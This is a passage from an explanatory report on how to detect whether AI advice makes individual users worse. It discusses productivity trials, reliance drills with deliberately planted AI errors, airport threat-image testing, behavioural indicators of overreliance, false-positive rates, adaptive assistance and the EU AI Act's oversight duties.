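Asking people whether the AI helps them is much easier, but they can be badly wrong. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) compared what 16 programmers believed about AI with how long their work took. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task.

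Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Before starting, they predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The programming trial measured speed, and a slower programmer may still write good code. But users are probably no better at noticing a loss of accuracy than a loss of speed, because they can time their work, while many wrong decisions are never discovered. The Colorado benefits officials liked a tool that didn't improve their work, which is another reason not to rely on users' opinions. The trial also can't show which programmers AI slowed down, because each completed only about 15 tasks.

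The slowdown is out of date. METR, the research organisation that ran the trial, began a second one with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and 47 new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. Programmers who say AI saves them time may therefore now be right, even if they are no better at judging this than before.

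METR doubts its new estimates because many programmers no longer want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some were less likely to finish a task after learning they couldn't use AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people more selective.

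Programmers expected AI to help most on the missing tasks, so the remaining tasks make it look less useful than it is. The same bias could lead a system that searches for harmed users to count someone who gains from AI as harmed. An employer could prevent this by assigning the tasks itself. But it would then have to withhold a tool that may help most users, which is hard to justify when patients' health depends on the decisions.

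Comparing users' performance with AI to their performance during periods without it can also hide harm if they have come to depend on AI, because their unaided performance has already fallen. The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that such dependence may develop.

### Recording the user's first answer

The two-step procedure described earlier, in which users answer before seeing the AI's advice, needs far fewer cases to detect harm than withholding the AI at random. Suppose the advice changes 8% of a user's answers from right to wrong and 3% from wrong to right, so that accuracy again falls by five points. Detecting that loss takes about 340 cases in total with the two-step procedure, compared with 2,500 with random withholding.

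Someone still has to find out the right answers, but only for the cases where the user changed their mind. An unchanged answer is equally right or wrong before and after the advice, so it doesn't affect the difference in accuracy. In the example, if each case has two possible answers, the user changes about 37 of the 340. A hospital could have a panel of experts review only those 37.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains why final answers alone don't show whether a user relied on the AI. When a user's own judgment matches the AI's advice, nobody can tell whether they relied on it or simply agreed with it. Reliance can be observed only when the user's first answer differs from the advice, by checking whether they switch.

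The main weakness of this method is that a user's first answer may be worse than the one they would give alone. People who know that advice is coming may think less carefully, and the record would then understate how much the AI harms them. Operators could check by comparing first answers with answers given when users know they will get no advice, but that comparison would again need many cases.

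If nobody knows the right answers, the records show only how often users switch to the AI's answer. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) calls the share of disagreements in which a user does this the "switch rate", and uses the right answers to measure overreliance and underreliance separately. The switch rate can't identify harmed users because switching at the same rate can help one person and harm another, as in the earlier model of a single decision.

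### Planting errors

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly put mistakes into some of an AI's advice and record whether users notice. Because the organisation plants the mistakes, it knows the right answers. Companies already test staff in a similar way by sending them fake scam emails.

The errors are easy to produce. In one example, Hunter and colleagues instructed GPT-4o Mini to mislead the user about the cause of a patient's unusual heart sound. The model answered that it was a narrowed heart valve and gave a short, plausible explanation. The correct answer was a hole between two chambers of the heart. Without the instruction to mislead, the model usually answered correctly.

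As in the mammography experiment, accepting planted errors doesn't show that a user is worse off with the AI overall. Hunter and colleagues define overreliance as following advice on a problem the user would solve better without it, so a fair drill has to use problems the user can normally solve alone.

Planted errors could also hurt someone. Hunter and colleagues suggest having managers time them to avoid emergencies, giving some doctors the power to suspend them, and, for the most dangerous work, such as controlling nuclear weapons, running drills only in training. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start rejecting good advice, or turn to AI tools that their employer can't monitor. The paper is a proposal and doesn't report a trial.

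Airports have used a related method for years. Software inserts X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of real passengers' bags, and records whether security officers spot them. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this, and that it also identifies officers who miss too many threats. When an officer reports a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was planted. A hospital could also reveal a planted error as soon as the doctor answers, before anyone treats the patient.

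The airport records show how much data it takes to judge one person. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them.

| Reliability | Suitable use | Planted images needed per officer |
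|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 93 to 189 |
| 0.8 | Minimum for decisions about individuals | 159 to 324 |
| 0.9 | Preferred for decisions about individuals | 357 to 728 |

The higher numbers come from the last six months of the data. By then, officers were catching so many of the planted images that their scores hardly differed, and no officer had seen the 728 images needed for a reliability of 0.9.

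If the same numbers applied to planted AI errors, a doctor who saw 50 cases a day, with errors in 3% of them, would need three to six months of testing for a first indication. A result reliable enough to justify consequences for that doctor could take one to two years.

Airport officers' scores on planted images predict their performance on real threats. When testers tried to smuggle prohibited items through security, officers whose scores were one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of catching them. The scores were predictive even though earlier research had found that about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Officers still caught a smaller share of the smuggled items than of the planted images, so a good score on planted errors may overstate how well someone handles real ones.

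Apparently, no one has published an example of a live system that measures whether AI makes each user's decisions worse. The closest existing example is airport screening, which repeatedly tests each officer during real work. But these tests measure how well officers find threats and don't compare their performance with and without AI.

### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes can eventually show whether a decision was right, but they are often delayed or missing. A cancer that a radiologist overlooks may not be found until years later. Serious outcomes are also too rare to provide much evidence about one user. In the Kenyan clinic trial, each clinical officer had only about two treatment failures.

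Ibrahim and colleagues point out that overreliance is harder to detect when people ask a chatbot about life choices, creative work or ethical questions, because there is no agreed standard for a correct answer. They also searched 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents and found that cases involving overreliance have become more common as AI use has spread. Such reports can reveal serious failures, but only those that someone noticed, and they don't show how often the same people would have gone wrong without AI.

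### What clicks and keystrokes reveal

Software can record how people work with a chatbot without knowing any right answers. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, investigated whether such records could reveal overreliance. They recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, to do three tasks with a GPT-4 chatbot that gave plausible but false information:

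- **Survival quiz:** People ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after being stranded on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot defended a wrong ranking. Everyone also did one version of the quiz without it.
- **Article summary:** People summarised a 700-word scientific article. The chatbot's version contained 11 errors.
- **Trip planning:** People planned a visit to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave 20 pieces of false information, such as wrong admission prices.

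People had 15 minutes for each task. For the summary and the trip, their overreliance score was the share of planted errors that ended up in their final answer. For the quiz, it was how much worse they did with the chatbot than without it.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided these records into segments of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar ones. Of the 154 groups it found, they kept 54 whose average overreliance held up in data set aside for testing. In 18 of those, overreliance was significantly high or low, and the researchers describe five patterns:

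| Behaviour | Task | People with high overreliance | People with low overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Trip | Copied and pasted 5 or 6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Copied 1 to 3 times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Reading the task | Summary, trip | Didn't show this pattern | Read the task carefully at the start |
| Checking back | Quiz | Returned to the chatbot's answer for each item | Read the answer, then ranked the items themselves |
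| Editing | Summary | Scrolled quickly and moved large blocks of text | Made small, precise changes |
| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Didn't show this pattern |

The last pattern, which covered only nine people, is the most surprising because pausing to question a chatbot looks like careful use. One participant reported explaining why they disagreed, "and it convinced me." The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stick to its errors when challenged, so questioning a chatbot without that instruction might help.

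Liu and colleagues haven't built a detector, and they write that their data are "insufficient to develop a predictive model". A detector would have to classify a new person correctly from their clicks, and the study doesn't report how often this would work. The study also assigned each segment the person's score for the whole task, so the records can't show when someone relied too much on the AI.

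Copying was linked to overreliance partly because the errors were in the chatbot's text, so anyone who pasted whole paragraphs pasted the errors too. With an accurate chatbot, the same habit would have produced accurate answers. The researchers note that people may copy because they are short of time, uninterested or new to the subject. A system that flagged heavy copying would therefore pick out many people who were sensibly saving time.

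The text that people write has the same limitation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how closely 47 people's writing about a short story matched an AI's suggestions. It also compared the suggestions with text by people who hadn't seen them, since answers to the same question overlap anyway. People who saw a complete AI answer wrote more like it, but the researchers had checked that the suggestions were accurate, so the similarity didn't indicate harm. They also excluded seven of the original 54 participants for using outside AI tools against instructions, which a workplace system might never detect.

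### What a warning would mean

Even a fairly accurate detector would be wrong about most of the people it flagged. Suppose an AI harms 100 of its 1,000 users, and a detector flags 80% of the harmed users and clears 80% of the others. It would flag 80 harmed users and 180 unharmed ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmed by the AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not harmed | 180 | 720 | 900 |
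| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flagged users, or about 31%, are harmed. Most of the flagged users are unharmed because there are nine times as many unharmed users as harmed ones overall.

Taking the AI away from everyone flagged could therefore do more harm than leaving it on. If the AI lowers each harmed user's accuracy by five points and raises everyone else's by five, removing it would help 80 of the flagged users and hurt 180 by the same amount. The gains from removal would match the losses only if the AI lowered harmed users' accuracy by 2.25 times as much as it raised the others'.

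A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first test's errors. Retesting the 260 people with the same accuracy would flag 64 harmed users and 36 others, so 64% of the people flagged twice would be harmed. But the two tests together would miss 36 of the 100 harmed users. It would make sense for a first warning to trigger only a minor step, such as closer testing or a reminder to check the AI's sources.

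### Does adapting the assistance help?

Adapting an AI to how much people rely on it can help those who rely on it too much. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, using a game in which people prescribed medicines to sick aliens by solving logic puzzles. Players had 20 minutes to treat as many as possible. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.

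In the first experiment, with 147 people, the researchers planted wrong advice in every fourth puzzle during the first ten minutes. They classed the half of participants who most often followed the AI's imperfect advice as overreliers. Responses to two planted errors of the best type were enough to classify 92% of participants correctly, which took about six minutes on average.

This is much faster than the airport figures would suggest, but the task was easier because the test only had to sort people into two equal halves. The 92% applies to a type of planted error that only about a quarter of participants saw. The planted errors also seem to have counted towards the overreliance rate they were meant to predict, which would make the prediction look more accurate than it was. If 10% of users were overreliers and the test classified 92% of each group correctly, 56% of the people it flagged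 would be overreliers.

Answer speed didn't improve the classification once the researchers had the responses to two planted errors, even though *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) had found that people who overrely more also answer faster. Personality tests didn't improve it either, and the traits linked to overreliance differed between the two experiments.

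In the second experiment, 526 people saw two planted errors and then received one of four kinds of assistance. The adapted version hid the AI's advice from overreliers when the AI was uncertain, and showed everyone else the advice on every puzzle. A mismatched version did the reverse. The table shows how many percentage points people scored above or below the AI.

| Assistance | Overreliers | Others | Everyone |
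|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted to the person | +3 | +5 | +4 |
| Mismatched | −3 | +8 | +3 |
| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 | +4 |
| Random mix, including no advice | −10 | +9 | 0 |

Overreliers did significantly better with the adapted version than with any other. For the other participants, the differences between versions could be due to chance, and the adapted version brought no significant gain across all participants (p = 0.11).

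These results also leave open the possibility that the system may not have needed to identify overreliers. Hiding uncertain advice from everyone would have given overreliers the adapted version (+3) and the others the mismatched version (+8). That is at least as good as adapting to each person, and the others also worked faster with the mismatched version, taking about 40 seconds per puzzle instead of 51.

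Hiding uncertain advice worked well partly because the researchers treated the AI as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. A real AI's confidence is a less reliable guide to whether its advice is right, so hiding its uncertain advice would protect people less and would also hide some good advice. The experiment also had no group that worked without AI throughout, so it can't show whether the AI had made the overreliers worse.

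*Adjust for Trust* instead adapts the assistance to how much a person trusts the AI at a given moment. Users saw reasons to accept the advice when their trust was low and reasons to doubt it when their trust was high. This reduced both underreliance and overreliance, and improved decision accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance.

A system can also learn when to advise each person by trying different kinds of help and gradually favouring whichever has worked best for them. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Modiste, a tool that does this with support such as an LLM's prediction or the consensus of experts. The paper's simulations suggest that personal policies beat a single policy for everyone only for some patterns of expertise. For example, someone who is strong on one topic and weak on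 another could get advice only where they need it.

In two experiments by Buçinca and Gajos, people with assistance of this kind made significantly more accurate decisions than people who always received the AI's answer, according to AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*. In many cases they were also more accurate than both people working alone and the AI alone. This approach could reduce harm without labelling anyone as a harmed user. But the system has to find out soon after each decision whether the decision was right, which is easy in an experiment with known answers and much harder in a clinic or a court. It also has to try kinds of help that turn out to be worse for some users before it can learn to avoid them.

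### Surveillance, unequal access and the law

Finding harmed users means collecting detailed records of how people work, and employers could use those records for other purposes. The browser extension in the study by Liu and colleagues recorded every pause longer than three seconds. Buser and colleagues report that EU rules already prescribe extra training for airport officers who score below a threshold, and that some airports reward or penalise officers for their scores.

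Withdrawing the AI from flagged users would also create unequal access. Most of the people in the example who lost it would have been better off keeping it, and they might fall behind colleagues who still had it. In Kenya, the entrepreneurs who did worse with AI already had weaker businesses. Excluding such people might protect them on average but would deny them any benefit from later improvements to the AI.

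The case for monitoring is strongest where mistakes seriously hurt other people, as in cancer screening, and where experts can agree on the right answer. Patients have an interest in knowing whether their doctor's software makes the doctor worse. Hospitals could make monitoring less intrusive by testing groups of users first, and by showing individual results only to the person concerned until there are enough cases to make those results reliable. Monitoring everyday writing or personal advice would be more intrusive and would reveal less about harm.

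The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name but doesn't require anyone to look for harmed users. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them. These overseers must be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits and help for judges. It takes effect on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I.

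Laux and Ruschemeier's *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that this is a duty to make awareness possible, that it falls mainly on AI providers, and that it will be hard to enforce. The paper argues that the focus on providers neglects system design and the conditions of use, which also cause automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the physicians in Pakistan followed planted errors after 20 hours of training. Harvard's engineering school reports a similar concern from Buçinca, who warns that many rules assume adding a person to an algorithm will reduce errors.

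The Act could also apply to the monitoring. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so an employer that used AI to search for harmed users might have to meet the same requirements for human oversight.
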